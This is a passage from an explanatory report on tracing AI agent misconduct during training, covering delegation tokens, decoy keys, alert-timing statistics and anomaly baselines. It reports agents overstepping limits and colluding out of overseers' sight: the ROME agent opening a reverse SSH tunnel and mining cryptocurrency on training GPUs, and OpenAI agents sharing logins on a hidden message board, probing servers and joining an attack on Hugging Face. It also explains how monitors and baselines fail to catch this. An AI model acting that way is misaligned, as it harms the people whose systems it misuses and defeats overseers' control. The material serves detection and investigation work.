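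*Back to the Future*, an August 2026 article from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), explains another weakness of most tokens. They are bearer tokens, so anyone who has a copy can use them. A newer method, Demonstrating Proof-of-Possession, ties a token to a private key that the holder must use with each request, so a copied token fails without the key. This method would have made it harder for agents to post usable logins on a message board, although an agent that still had the key could have made requests for the others.

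### Tokens that name both the person and the software

An episode's own login identifies the software but not the person it is working for. An extension to OAuth, the most common standard for granting software limited access to online services, can record both. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) published the extension's rules in 2020 as *RFC 8693*, by Jones, Nadalin and colleagues.

They distinguish impersonation from delegation. Under impersonation, software receives a token that identifies it as the user, and the service it contacts cannot tell the two apart. Under delegation, the software keeps its own identity and the token records that it is acting for someone else. If a researcher named Dana launched a training job, which then started an episode, the relevant part of a delegation token might look like this:

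```
{
  "sub": "dana@lab.example",
  "act": {
    "sub": "episode-48213",
    "act": { "sub": "training-job-77" }
  }
}
```

The first "sub", short for subject, identifies the person whose authority the software is using. The outer "act", short for actor, identifies the software now using that authority, and the inner "act" identifies the software that used it before. If a service logged all three, an investigator could read the last three steps of the trace in a single entry.

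This works only if the developer sets up the program to present two tokens when it asks for a new one, one for the person and one for itself. If it presents only the person's, it gets an impersonation token, and the log records only Dana's name. Exchanging one token for another also creates no lasting link between them, so canceling the old token does not necessarily cancel the new one. An investigator tracing a token's origin needs the records of the service that issued it.

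The token's history of earlier actors also calls for caution. A service that receives the token must base its decision on the subject and the current actor, and must treat earlier actors as information only. Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues (2026), in *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, note that the standard has no common rules for preserving or checking this history as a token passes between services. If an actor is missing from the history, it may not have been involved, or a service may have dropped it. They propose ways to record the chain, some of which would let the recipient verify it.

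### Planted credentials

A developer can also put false credentials where an intruder or an AI agent straying from its task might find them. No legitimate program needs these credentials, so any attempt to use one is worth investigating. *CISA Releases Cyber Decoy Guidance to Strengthen Critical Infrastructure Defenses* (Arghire, 2026) reports that the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published advice on decoys in September. OpenAI says it is adding "deception-based tripwires" to its research systems.

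If every sandbox contains a different false key, investigators can trace a leaked key to the sandbox it came from. Suppose a key planted in sandbox 4,812 is used in a login attempt from sandbox 9,003. The two sandboxes should have no contact, so the attempt shows that information is passing between them. At OpenAI, a few such keys might have drawn attention to the message board if an agent had found one and posted it for others to try.

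*CISA's new decoy guidance*, by Tracebit, which sells decoys, recommends starting with a single decoy. One may be enough to detect snooping, but tracing a leak to one of 10,000 sandboxes requires a different decoy key in each. Software has to insert each key as it creates the sandbox, because a key that a developer puts in the image will appear in every sandbox made from that image.

The use of a planted false key does not show who used it. It could have been an agent, an intruder who got into the sandbox, or an employee who could read the sandbox's files. In hacking evaluations, agents may also try every key they find because that is part of the task. The key's location can help narrow down who used it. An agent is unlikely to find a key planted in a folder that only employees can read unless the agent has left its sandbox, so use of that key points more toward a person or a serious escape.

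### Where the standards stand

Standards for identifying software in general are well established, but those for AI agents are at an early stage. NIST's cybersecurity center, the NCCoE, began its work in February 2026 with a concept paper by Booth and colleagues. Its questions include how to tell agents from people, how to connect an agent's actions to a person's authorization, and whether an agent's identity should last only as long as its task. *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026) reports more than 600 formal responses.

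The center eventually wants to publish a guide with working examples. In mid-November, NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization* still listed the project as seeking comments ("SI" stands for super intelligence, the US government's current term for AI). The center had released a summary of the responses and an online collection of resources, but no guide. Its proposed examples cover office assistants, security tools and software development, but not training systems. NIST (2026) has finished guidelines, applicable to any kind of software, on protecting identity and access tokens from misuse.

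Work on delegation at the IETF consists of proposals by individuals. McGuinness (2026), in *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation*, argues that existing specifications have no consistent way to describe delegated actors across different kinds of tokens. The proposal would keep three things separate in every token: the registered application, the person who gave permission, and the actor using it. It would also label the type of actor, which could let a log distinguish an AI agent from an ordinary program. Its April version expired on November 1. The June proposal by Prasad and colleagues expires on December 17 unless they renew it.

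The OpenID Foundation (2026), which develops standards for logging in across websites, told NIST in March that identity was a neglected part of agent security and that common practice often broke basic security principles. OpenAI's shared login is a good example, since it went against long-standing advice not to share credentials. Developers can fix that without new standards, because existing tools can issue separate, short-lived credentials. Keeping a reliable record of who delegated what to whom across several companies probably does need further agreement.

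### What a valid login leaves open

A login record shows which credential was used. At Hugging Face, some of the credentials belonged to customers who had nothing to do with the attack, including the 14 that an agent had found in a public dataset and shared. Requests made with those credentials would have appeared to come from the customers. An investigator might reasonably have guessed that the credentials were stolen, but nothing in the login record would have suggested that an AI agent had stolen them.

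The same confusion can arise without any theft. Many people run coding agents on their own computers, under their own accounts. NIST warns that this lets the agent impersonate its user and undermines non-repudiation, which means having evidence that keeps a person from credibly denying an action. If an engineer at an AI company and the engineer's coding agent use the same account, investigators cannot tell from a log which of them was responsible for a suspicious download. They could begin investigating the engineer as a suspected insider because of a command the engineer never typed or saw.

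Approval records are also weaker evidence than they look. Some agents ask a person to confirm sensitive actions, and the log shows that the person agreed. But NIST points out that people who receive too many requests start clicking "allow" without reading them. Attackers already exploit this habit by sending repeated login prompts until the victim accepts one.

Suppose a developer has fixed all of this, so that every episode has its own credential, which works only inside its sandbox and includes the name of the person who launched the job. The 3 a.m. connection then traces to episode 48213, training job 77 and Dana. The investigator can rule out the other 9,999 sandboxes and an outsider using a copied token from another computer. But all four original explanations remain possible, since even an outside attacker could have launched the job with Dana's password.

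In their guidance on incidents in AI training, the US agencies NIST, NSA and CISA define a "control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant actions that break its limits and that neither its operator nor an adversary told it to take. If an attacker planted instructions in something the agent read, the guidance counts the resulting actions as instructed, and so does not treat them as the primary cause of a control incident. The agent would use the same credential whether or not it was instructed, so investigators cannot tell the two cases apart from identity records alone. They also have to find out what the agent was asked to do and what it read before it acted.

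## Matching security alerts to the records of a training run

When identity records don't show which episode was responsible, as with OpenAI's shared login, investigators can compare the timing of the alerts and the episodes. If suspicious traffic appears only while certain episodes are running code, those episodes are probably connected to it. Researchers affiliated with the Chinese company Alibaba traced firewall alerts this way when training ROME, their agent model.

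### The ROME alerts

*Let It Flow*, a long paper about building and training agents, devotes only a few paragraphs to the incident. The training curves, which chart measures such as reward during a run, showed no sign of trouble before Alibaba Cloud's firewall raised its alerts. The firewall flagged attempts to probe the internal network as well as traffic that looked like cryptocurrency mining.

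The team called people in urgently. One of its two early suspicions was an outside compromise, which was reasonable. In 2021, Trend Micro's *Groups Target Alibaba ECS Instances for Cryptojacking* described several criminal groups breaking into Alibaba's cloud servers to mine cryptocurrency. Training servers are attractive for this because their graphics processors (GPUs) are good at the calculations that some cryptocurrencies require.

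A break-in of this kind doesn't always leave obvious signs of how the intruder got in. *SecRespond* (2026), a benchmark that tests AI agents on investigating hacked computers, includes two staged mining intrusions. In one, the investigator receives five alerts, for a successful password-guessing attack, a suspicious scheduled task, a changed startup setting, the mining program and its outbound connection. In the other, the investigator receives only two alerts, both about a remote-control connection to the outside. The intruder's other changes triggered no alerts, and the intruder forged the mining program's file date to confuse anyone reconstructing the timeline. So even if the ROME team had looked for a forced entry and found none, they couldn't have ruled out an intruder.

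The violations then recurred intermittently across several runs, with no clear pattern in time. A misconfigured firewall could explain how the traffic got out, but not what was generating it.

The team compared the times of the firewall alerts with its system telemetry and reinforcement learning records. The outbound traffic consistently coincided with specific episodes in which the agent called tools and ran code. The team saw in the logs that the agent itself had started the actions that led to the traffic. In one instance, the agent set up a reverse SSH tunnel, a connection opened from the inside that gives an outside computer a way back in. It also used GPUs meant for training to mine cryptocurrency. The tasks did not ask for or require the tunnel or the mining.

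The team concluded that the agent had done this spontaneously, as a side effect of reinforcement learning. They then reviewed the logs of the whole dataset, sorted the unsafe behavior they found into categories, and built training examples to teach the model to avoid it.

### Lining up the clocks and the episodes

In a hypothetical case, a firewall raises 200 alerts about one training server over 12 days (288 hours), and the security team wants to know whether the agents on it caused them.

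The firewall and the training software keep separate clocks, so the team first looks for events that both recorded, such as package downloads. If the firewall's times are always 40 seconds later, the team subtracts 40 seconds from them. It repeats the check for several dates, because clocks drift.

Next it lists the periods when an agent's code was running. These are shorter than the episodes because an agent spends much of its time waiting for the model to produce text. *Let It Flow* cites earlier work in which agents' interaction with their environments took more than 15 percent of total training time. In the example, agents' code was running for 43 of the 288 hours, also about 15 percent. A command can start a program that keeps running in the background, so each period should extend until every program started in it has ended.

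On a server with many sandboxes, this list soon becomes useless. If each sandbox runs code 15 percent of the time, independently of the others, at least one of ten is running code 80 percent of the time, and at least one of 20 is running code 96 percent of the time. Almost any alert would then match some episode. The platform used for ROME can run tens of thousands of environments at once. To match an alert to a particular sandbox there, the team needs the translation log or some other record of which sandbox sent the traffic.

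Uncertain clocks cause a milder version of the same problem. Suppose each code-running period lasts a minute and the clocks may disagree by up to a minute in either direction. To be safe, the team has to extend each period by a minute at both ends, which triples its length and raises the share of time covered from 15 percent to as much as 45 percent.

### Comparing the match with chance

One mining program can raise many of the 200 alerts, so they don't each count as separate evidence. A program that loses its connection may try again every minute, and each attempt can raise an alert. If the first attempt happens while an agent's code is running, the next few probably will too, whatever started the program. The team therefore groups alerts less than an hour apart into bursts. This leaves 12 bursts, all of which begin while an agent's code is running.

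If the bursts were unrelated to the agents and independent of each other, the probability of each falling within a code-running period would be *f*, the share of time those periods cover. The probability that all *k* bursts match by chance would then be *f*^*k*. In the example, this is 0.15^12, or about 1.3 in 10 billion. If the periods covered 95 percent of the time, it would be 0.95^12, or about 54 percent, and the match would be almost no evidence that the bursts were related to the agents.

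| Share of time when agents' code is running | Chance that all 12 bursts match | Result of wrongly counting 200 separate alerts |
|---|---|---|
| 15% | 1.3 in 10 billion | About 1 in 10^165 |
| 50% | 1 in 4,096 | About 1 in 10^60 |
| 80% | 7% | About 1 in 10^19 |
| 95% | 54% | About 1 in 29,000 |

In the bottom row, an investigator who counted every alert as independent would report odds of 29,000 to one against coincidence, even though a coincidence was slightly more likely than not.

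Poor clocks are less damaging here, because even at 45 percent coverage the chance of 12 matches is only about 1 in 14,500. The case also holds if one burst fails to match, since at 15 percent coverage the chance of at least 11 matches out of 12 is about 9 in a billion. The team should still investigate that burst, which may come from a background program that outlived its episode or have a different cause.

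### Shifting the timeline at random

Even well-separated bursts of alerts may not be independent. Suppose agents' code runs only in a nightly batch from midnight to 3:36 a.m., which is 15 percent of the day. The server also checks for software updates at 2 a.m. every night, and each check sets off a burst of firewall alerts. After 12 nights, all 12 bursts have fallen within the batch's hours. The formula again gives a probability of 1.3 in 10 billion that this would happen by chance, although the agents did not cause any of the alerts.

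A random-shift test avoids this mistake. The team shifts the whole list of alerts along the calendar by a random amount, moving any that run off the end back to the beginning, and counts how many bursts of alerts now fall within code-running periods. It repeats this thousands of times with different shifts. Each shift changes how the alerts line up with the code-running periods but keeps the spacing within each list, including any clusters or nightly patterns. The result is the share of shifts that match at least as well as the real timeline.

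In the nightly case, all 12 bursts move together, landing inside the batch in 15 percent of the shifts and missing it in the rest. The test therefore gives a probability of 15 percent, which is fair because the 12 nights amount to a single coincidence repeated. If the bursts and episodes occur at irregular times, hardly any shift will reproduce 12 matches. If none of 9,999 shifts does, the team can report a probability of about 1 in 10,000, counting the real timeline as one of the 10,000 arrangements. This is much weaker evidence than a probability of 1.3 in 10 billion would be, but it relies on fewer assumptions.

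The test can still mislead if alerts and episodes both cluster at certain hours for unrelated reasons, such as staff starting most jobs and software updates in the afternoon. Shifting by whole days removes that problem because afternoons stay aligned with afternoons. But a 12-day record allows only 11 such shifts besides the real arrangement, so the lowest p-value the test can give is 1 in 12, or about 8 percent, and the team would need a longer record to get a lower one.

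Searching widely for a match also makes coincidences more likely. If the team checks 5,000 tasks against the alerts, and each has a 1-in-10,000 chance of matching by coincidence, it should expect about one false match for every two such searches. A simple remedy is to pick the suspect task using the early alerts and test it only on later ones. The ROME violations recurred across several runs, which would have allowed this check.

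### Reading the commands that match

A good match shows that the traffic is connected with the episodes, but it doesn't prove that the agent caused the traffic, because a training server does most of its unusual work while agents' code is running. The team therefore has to read what the agent did just before each burst.

The clearest case is a transcript containing a command that starts a mining program or names the outside address the firewall recorded. The model wrote that command, so it chose the action, although it may have been following instructions planted in something it read. If the command installs a package or runs a project's tests and mining starts a few seconds later, the model chose to run the command, but whoever wrote the code may have added the mining. If the transcript contains nothing relevant, the cause may be a program already in the sandbox's image or a command that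 an insider added to the task's setup.

A tool call that caused the traffic must have come before it. A steady delay between the two is better evidence than a match in time alone. If every burst of traffic starts three to five seconds after a tool call, something in those calls is very likely causing the traffic.

Investigators can also compare the matching episodes with each other. If they all used one image or installed one package, and other episodes of the same model caused no trouble, the image or package is the first thing to suspect. If they involved unrelated tasks and software, and became more frequent as training went on, the model probably learned the behavior. ROME's training system tracks which model version began each episode so that it can discard episodes from versions that are too old. Investigators could use the same information to check whether the behavior increased from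 one version to the next.

### Pausing and replaying the run

Besides observing, the team can pause the agents while leaving the server, its network connection and all its other software running. If the bursts stop during the pause and return when the agents resume, they almost certainly depend on the run.

The pause has to be long enough that a quiet period is unlikely to be chance. If bursts come at random and average one a day, a single day will be quiet 37 percent of the time, three days 5 percent of the time, and five days less than 1 percent of the time. Keeping processors idle for three days is expensive. It costs less to pause the agents on half of the affected servers, chosen at random, and compare the two halves.

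Some training systems also pause automatically. The one described in *Let It Flow* suspends the agents' work whenever it copies updated weights to the machines that generate text. Each pause may be short, but a long run has many, and the team can check whether bursts ever start during them without having to stop the run. Programs that an agent has already started may keep running through a pause, so when a burst starts is more informative than whether it continues.

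Pausing the agents isn't enough by itself to determine who is responsible for suspicious traffic. If the traffic continues, it might come from a mining program that the agent left behind, or from a person using a tunnel that the agent opened. If it stops, it might have come from a malicious package that only the agents' code was running, or from an intruder who noticed the pause and went quiet. Pausing is still often worthwhile because it stops the agents from causing further harm. The team should freeze the sandboxes rather than delete them, since it needs their files for the next step.

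In that step, the team creates a new sandbox from the same image, cuts it off from real networks, and replays the recorded commands one at a time with no model attached. If an ordinary package installation sets off the mining, the package is to blame. If mining begins only when a command explicitly starts a mining program, the model started the mining deliberately. Investigators can also replay an episode with the model attached and suspect inputs removed, which helps to detect planted instructions.

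Replays can fail for mundane reasons. A public registry may have removed the package since the incident, or the package may activate only when it can reach the internet. A replay that includes the model needs a saved copy of the version that ran the original episode, and it needs many attempts because the model may act differently each time. *Let It Flow* reports no pause or replay.

### How well the ROME conclusion holds up

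The paper leaves out how many alerts there were, when they occurred, how much of the time agents were running code, and what the commands were, so no one else can repeat the analysis. The traffic "consistently coincided" with certain episodes, but without the share of time covered, a reader can't tell whether the match is closer to the top or bottom row of the table. The reference to specific episodes suggests a fairly narrow match, and the absence of a clear pattern in time makes a nightly job unlikely. The tool calls in the logs are better evidence than the timing, provided they contained what the team believed they did.

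In *Deviant Machines*, Lemieux and Abouzeid (2026) apply theories from criminology to the 2026 incidents. They separate evidence that an agent acted from evidence about why it acted, and they accept a causal explanation only where some evidence distinguishes it from competing explanations. By that standard, the ROME paper makes a reasonable case that the agent's code caused the traffic, but it gives much less evidence that the model came up with the mining and the tunnel by itself.

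The main alternative to agent misbehavior is a malicious package. *sfv's Shortform*, a discussion on the web forum LessWrong, raises this possibility and points out that a reverse tunnel would be almost useless to an agent already working inside Alibaba Cloud, but very useful to an outsider who wanted to get in and look for ways to mine cryptocurrency. An agent might have opened one anyway, since agents do many pointless things, but a tunnel together with mining is what one would expect from ordinary criminal software.

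Such software had many ways to get into ROME's training. The team drew programming tasks from more than 20,000 public code repositories, and its agents built and ran the code. Malicious packages aimed at Alibaba's customers do exist. OSV's *MAL-2026-916* (2026), an entry in a public database of software flaws, records a series of Python packages that impersonated Alibaba Cloud and hid what their code did. The database published the entry in February 2026, after the ROME paper appeared, so it illustrates the danger but is not evidence about this case. Instructions can pose the same threat. Chang (2026), in *China sounds alarm over AI ‘skills’ that evade guard rails*, reports a warning from CNCERT, a Chinese cybersecurity agency, that malicious "skills" (add-ons for AI systems) could trick users into running mining software.

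After the incident, the ROME team tested its agents against such attacks by planting malicious files and vulnerable packages in code, and by giving the agents tools with hostile descriptions. The paper doesn't mention checking whether a similar attack had caused the original alerts. The team may well have had the records to check, because a relay in its platform handled every request to the model, and each request included the episode's full history up to that point.

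Critics have also questioned which model was responsible. A reader commenting on the LessWrong post *The first confirmed instance of an LLM going rogue* pointed out that the paper describes the incident in its section on preparing data, not the one on training. ROME learned partly from episodes that stronger models had produced, including Anthropic's Claude and a large model from Alibaba's Qwen family, so one of them might have been responsible. But the paper explicitly connects the behavior with reinforcement learning and mentions comparing the alerts with reinforcement learning records. That favors ROME, though the wording is loose enough to leave some doubt, and a match in time would look the same for either model.

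Other commenters discussed a prediction market on the case. People who bet against the paper's account there had proposed that an outsider had planted instructions or that an employee was using the model to mine. One commenter could not imagine that competent researchers would read the logs and miss either. Another replied, "I absolutely can imagine that." The paper names only a misconfiguration and an outside compromise as early suspicions, and does not discuss an insider. Anyone who could edit a task or its image could have made mining coincide exactly with the agent's episodes.

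The authors may have replied to the criticism. A comment under the same LessWrong post quotes a statement from an X account called FutureLab2025 and attributes it to Alibaba, but doesn't show that the account speaks for the company or the paper's authors. According to the statement, the model had been asked to investigate unusually high processor use on a server and decided to simulate a cryptocurrency miner to create a suspicious process. The account also said that monitoring caught this immediately and that everything happened in a strictly isolated sandbox, with no effect outside it.

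If this is true, the mining has a much more ordinary explanation than a model seeking resources. Reinforcement learning often repeats the same task many times, so a single odd task could also explain the recurrences. But the statement is hard to reconcile with the paper, which reports that the behavior went beyond the intended sandbox, diverted real GPUs from training, and at first looked like a conventional security incident. The quoted text does not mention the tunnel. The statement is too poorly sourced to overturn the paper, but it is a reason to publish the task descriptions.

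The extensive press coverage adds almost no evidence because it repeats a single source, just as 50 alerts from one mining program count only once. Axios' *This AI agent freed itself and started secretly mining crypto* brought the story wide attention in March 2026, two months after the paper came out, but Axios got no immediate response from the team or Alibaba. The Block's *Alibaba-linked AI agent hijacked GPUs for unauthorized crypto mining, researchers say* (2026) relies on the same few paragraphs of the paper. Semafor's *Chinese AI agent attempts unauthorized crypto mining* (2026) adds that ROME "was stopped", which the paper's account of the incident does not report. The OECD's incident database has an entry with an AI-generated summary, but its reasons for listing the case are about other events. Live Science's *An experimental AI agent broke out of its testing environment* acknowledges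 that the trigger for the mining is unclear.

The team could probably clear up much of this by publishing the text of the commands that came just before the traffic and saying who controlled the computer at the far end of the tunnel. Mining software also usually needs an account to pay, and that account would be especially revealing. If it belonged to a known criminal group, a malicious package or planted instruction would become by far the most likely explanation. If it belonged to an employee, that would suggest an insider. If the agent had made up an account that nobody could use, or copied one from an example in software documentation, the paper's conclusion would look much stronger.

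## Learning what normal activity looks like and flagging departures

The ROME team could compare alerts with episodes only because a firewall had already picked out some suspicious traffic. Security software does this in two main ways, which Axelsson's *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000) calls signature detection and anomaly detection. Signature detection looks for things that someone has decided in advance are bad, such as a known mining program. Anomaly detection flags whatever is unusual for a particular user or computer. It needs a baseline, a statistical description of normal activity, but it can catch attacks nobody foresaw. That makes it appealing for catching insiders, intruders with stolen passwords and AI agents, all of which can do harm with valid logins.

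### Turning a session into a score

Suppose a company wants a baseline for Dana, the researcher who launched the training job in the earlier example. Its software reduces every session on Dana's account to a few features, such as the login time, the servers reached and the amount of data sent. It then counts how often each value has occurred in the past. A common way to score a new session is to add up the negative logarithms of these frequencies:

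score = −log₂ *p*₁ − log₂ *p*₂ − log₂ *p*₃

Here *p*₁, *p*₂ and *p*₃ are the shares of past sessions with the same value of each feature. Statisticians call the result the negative log-likelihood. With base-2 logarithms the unit is bits, and each extra bit means the session is half as likely.

| Feature | Ordinary session | Score in bits | 3 a.m. session | Score in bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Login time | Daytime (31 in 32) | 0.05 | Night (1 in 32) | 5 |
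| Servers reached | All familiar (63 in 64) | 0.02 | One new server (1 in 64) | 6 |
| Data sent outside | None (15 in 16) | 0.09 | Some (1 in 16) | 4 |
| Total | | 0.16 | | 15 |

A score of 15 bits corresponds to one session in 32,768 only if the features are independent. Suppose Dana sends data outside in every night session. Suppose also that Dana reaches new servers in half of the night sessions and never during the day. All three features then occur together in one session in 64, and the correct score is 6 bits. Better models therefore account for combinations of features. For numerical features, the Mahalanobis distance measures how far a session lies from the average after allowing for features that tend to rise and fall together.

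The order of commands can also be a feature. The software estimates the probability of each command given the one before it, so a common command can still get a high anomaly score if it rarely follows the preceding command.

An account's history is often too short to judge the account by. If Dana has never used a server, its frequency is zero and the score is infinite. A common solution is to blend the account's history with that of a peer group, such as Dana's team. With 80 percent of the weight on Dana's history and 20 percent on the team's, a server that is new to Dana but appears in a quarter of the team's sessions gets a probability of 5 percent, or 4.3 bits. One that is new to Dana and appears in one team session in 1,000 gets 12.3 bits.

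Finally, someone has to choose the score above which a session triggers an alert. If analysts can investigate 20 of 100,000 sessions a day, the threshold should be set so that only the top 0.02 percent exceed it. Raising it further would reduce false alarms but miss more attacks.

Google has taken the idea of a peer group much further with a detector it has used against insider threats since 2018, described in *Facade* (Kantchelian, Neo and colleagues, 2024). The detector produces a score each time someone opens a document, a database table or an internal web service. One neural network turns facts about the person, such as their role, projects and meetings, into a list of numbers. Another does the same for the resource, using facts about who has opened it before. Training brings the two lists close together for normal access, and the distance between them is the score.

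An engineer can therefore open an unfamiliar file without raising an alert if close colleagues use it. Opening a single file can also trigger an alert, whereas a detector that looks for unusual volume catches a theft only after a lot of data has been taken. Google had too few real incidents to learn from, so it assumed that nearly all of its records were harmless. To stand in for attacks, it created examples of access that had never happened.

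### Why most alerts are false

Suppose a company records a million sessions a day, of which 10 are malicious. Its detector catches 99 percent of malicious sessions and raises a false alarm on only 0.1 percent of harmless ones. On an average day it produces 9.9 correct alerts and about 1,000 false ones. Its precision, the share of alerts that are correct, is:

9.9 / (9.9 + 1,000) ≈ 1%

A detector that is right about 99.9 percent of sessions can still be wrong about 99 percent of its alerts if harmless sessions vastly outnumber harmful ones. Overlooking this is called the base-rate fallacy.

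| False-alarm rate | False alerts a day | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10,000 | 0.1% |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 1% |
| 0.01% | 100 | 9% |
| 0.001% | 10 | 50% |

Axelsson worked through a similar case, a small site with a few dozen users and a million audit records a day, 20 of them left by two intrusions. If a detector flagged all 20 and raised a false alarm on only one in 100,000 of the other records, 66 percent of its alarms would be correct. With a detection rate of 70 percent, that figure would fall only to 58 percent, so the false-alarm rate matters far more. Axelsson also cited research on operators of power stations, paper mills and ships, which suggested that most people lose faith in an alarm system well before half of its alarms are false.

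Kantchelian and colleagues report false-alarm rates below 0.01 percent for detecting attackers, counted per employee per day, and as low as 0.0003 percent for single events. With about 100,000 employees, the first rate means at most ten people are wrongly flagged a day, which matches their target of ten investigations. They measured these rates by mixing simulated attacks into Google's real activity. They accept that such a strict threshold misses more attacks, so a detector with their false-alarm rate would probably not keep the 99 percent detection rate the table assumes.

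Another approach is to require two separate signs of trouble. If two detectors each have a false-alarm rate of 0.1 percent and their errors are independent, both will wrongly flag the same session about once a day in the example. They will both flag an average of 9.8 of the 10 malicious sessions, which raises precision to 91 percent. In practice, the errors are rarely independent, since a single software upgrade can trigger both detectors.

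### The data behind published results

Companies rarely publish records of their employees' activity, so most research uses artificial data. The most commonly used datasets come from the CERT division of Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, which also keeps a collection of more than 1,000 real insider cases. The datasets imitate the logins, emails, file use, web visits and device connections of an invented company. According to *Insight-LLM* (2025), the popular version r4.2 has 1,000 employees and 32.8 million recorded activities. Experts added 7,316 malicious activities by 70 of the employees.

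In r4.2, 7 percent of the staff are malicious insiders. *Deep Learning for Insider Threat Detection* (2020) notes that another version, r6.2, has only five among 4,000 people. A detector that flags 99 percent of malicious insiders and 1 percent of innocent people would have a precision of 88 percent on r4.2 but 11 percent on r6.2. Researchers can therefore make the same detector look good or bad by choosing which version to test it on.

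CERT's harmless activity is a bigger weakness. The CERT software generated it by random sampling, and Kantchelian and colleagues argue that real employees are far less predictable, so false-alarm rates measured on CERT are probably too low. Even those rates are often around 1 percent, which is too high for Google to use. *OrgForge-IT* (2026), which introduces a competing synthetic benchmark, adds that CERT's design doesn't guarantee that its different logs agree with each other. CERT also has no social engineering, in which someone tricks an employee, and none of the chat threads and code reviews that fill a modern company's records.

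Los Alamos National Laboratory, a US government research center, instead released 58 days of real records from its own network, with names replaced by codes. The records include more than a billion authentication events, mostly logins. About 750 of these, or roughly one in 1.4 million, are labeled as the work of a red team, a group hired to imitate attackers. Malicious activity is far rarer here than in CERT. Nobody can be sure that every unlabeled login was harmless. The labeled events are also compromises of other people's accounts, so they are better for testing whether a detector can find an intruder than a disloyal employee.

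Recent detectors are hard to compare even when they use the same data. *Insight-LLM* trained on activity from 2010 and was tested on the first half of 2011, which resembles real use. *MambaITD* (2025) trained on 80 percent of the data, with artificial malicious examples added, and was tested on the other 20 percent. If the split was random, sessions from one insider's crime could have ended up in both parts, making the test too easy. *User-Based Sequential Modeling with Transformer Encoders for Insider Threat Detection* (2025) describes a detector trained only on normal activity, so it could not memorize the crimes.

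The choice of measure also makes results hard to interpret. *Signal Decomposition Reveals Structure in Insider Threat Detection under Sparse Temporal Data* (2026) notes that many CERT studies report how well a detector ranks malicious activity above harmless activity, but not how many false alarms an analyst would face. Accuracy is even less informative. In *An Ethically Grounded LLM-Based Approach to Insider Threat Synthesis and Detection* (2025), two language models, both now outdated, looked for four malicious entries among 385. A program that called every entry harmless would have been 99 percent accurate while missing all four. Both models found all four, but one had a false-alarm rate slightly above 10 percent, or about 40 false alarms.

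In *A Hybrid Insider Threat Detection Framework Combining Multi-Agent Simulation, Layered SIEM Correlation*, Kausar, Muallem and colleagues (2026) report one of the better results on false alarms. (SIEM software collects security records in one place.) They simulated a company with eight malicious insiders. Their basic detector wrongly confirmed an average of 33.7 cases per run. A version that required several kinds of evidence to match averaged only 0.2, but it took longer to confirm real cases.

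But the simulated employees had explicit goals and plans, and the software passed signals about these to the detector, which is information no employer has. The researchers also report fewer false positives on CERT data, using 252 of the 1,000 users in r4.2. If those 252 include all 70 malicious insiders, more than a quarter of the users tested were malicious.

### Why agents are harder to baseline

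Baselines do not transfer well even between offices. Kausar and colleagues trained an email classifier on messages from Enron, an American energy company, and found that it failed on emails from a different kind of workplace until they retrained it. A system full of AI agents differs from an office much more than two offices differ from each other, and several of the usual assumptions do not hold there.

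An agent may have no history to compare its activity against. Elastic, a security software company, offers rules that raise an alert when an identity makes a certain kind of cloud request for the first time. These rules are useful for monitoring an employee who has worked somewhere for years. But if every episode has its own credential, which is good practice for tracing, even routine requests count as new in each episode. The baseline then has to describe something that lasts longer than the account, such as the task or the model.

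Normal activity also differs by task. Suppose a tenth of all episodes are hacking tests, and half of those include a network scan. Among the other episodes, which involve tasks such as filling in spreadsheets, one in 100,000 does. A single baseline for all agents gives every scan a probability of about 5 percent, or 4.3 bits of surprise. With separate baselines, a scan scores 1 bit in a hacking test and 16.6 bits in a spreadsheet task. The single baseline would therefore hide the spreadsheet-task scan, which most needs explaining, among the routine scans from hacking tests.

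On May 8, an agent working on a spreadsheet task at OpenAI could not open some linked files, so it tried to break into the package server to reach the internet. The same attempt by an agent in a hacking test would be much less surprising, though not necessarily less serious.

Training also changes the agent. Suppose that early in a run one episode in 8,192 probes systems outside its sandbox, so each such episode scores 13 bits. Later, one in 128 does, and each scores 7 bits. If the threshold is 10 bits and the baseline keeps updating, the alerts stop partway through the run, even though probing has become 64 times as common. An updating baseline could have hidden the rise in probing that OpenAI found, although OpenAI does not say in its published account whether it used one.

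A baseline can come to include misconduct even when the model stays the same. OpenAI's agents wrote their first stray file to the package server on April 20 and began leaving messages there on May 12. The message board therefore existed throughout the 30 days before the port-sweep alert of June 27, and a detector trained on that period would have classified notes between agents as normal. Axelsson warned that an attacker could deliberately teach a detector to accept illegitimate activity, but agents can have the same effect without trying. Agents needed the server only to download software, so it would help to have a fixed rule that any file they wrote to it required an explanation, however often this happened.

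Copies of one model also undermine the way Google's Facade reduces false alarms. Facade drops a suspicious event if several people with similar coworkers did much the same thing at about the same time, since they probably had a shared business reason. Kantchelian and colleagues argue that this is safe as long as compromising several people is much harder than compromising one. That assumption fails for agents. Hundreds of them joined the attack on Hugging Face, and a filter that treated agents like employees could have discarded the alerts because so many agents did the same thing.

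### A baseline for each task and model version

One response is to measure how unusual an action is for the kind of task, the version of the model, and the setup (its tools and instructions). The score becomes −log₂ *p*(action | task, version, setup), where the vertical bar means "given".

OpenAI found that agents were more likely to use the message board when they were allowed more reasoning. After the incident, it also found that the rate at which a model compromised systems during ExploitGym tasks could be more than 100 times lower when the model ran with a commercial product's instructions and surrounding software. A baseline from the product would therefore be a poor guide to how the same model behaves in a test.

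The difficulty of the task also matters. The evaluation had 898 tasks, 198 of which no model had ever solved. Those 198 accounted for 93 percent of the tasks discussed on the message board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up there as one that some model had solved. A developer could flag in advance any task with no known solution and watch its episodes more closely.

Dividing the data this finely leaves few episodes in each group. With 5,000 tasks and 50 model versions there are 250,000 combinations, so even three million episodes a day provide an average of only 12 for each, too few to show whether an action happens once in 10,000 episodes. As with Dana's team, the remedy is to group similar tasks and blend each task's history with that of its group.

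To deal with drift, a developer can keep a frozen baseline from an early, reviewed version of the model alongside a baseline that updates. The frozen baseline will also flag harmless changes, such as episodes getting longer as the model improves, so someone has to review the differences before accepting them as normal.

A more direct check is to run successive versions on the same tasks. Suppose the old version probes outside systems in 4 of 10,000 episodes and the new one does so in 31 of 10,000. If both were equally likely to probe, the new version would account for at least 31 of the 35 cases in fewer than two of every million comparisons. As with repeated alerts from one mining program, this calculation overstates the evidence if the cases are connected, for example if one agent found a weakness and told 30 others.

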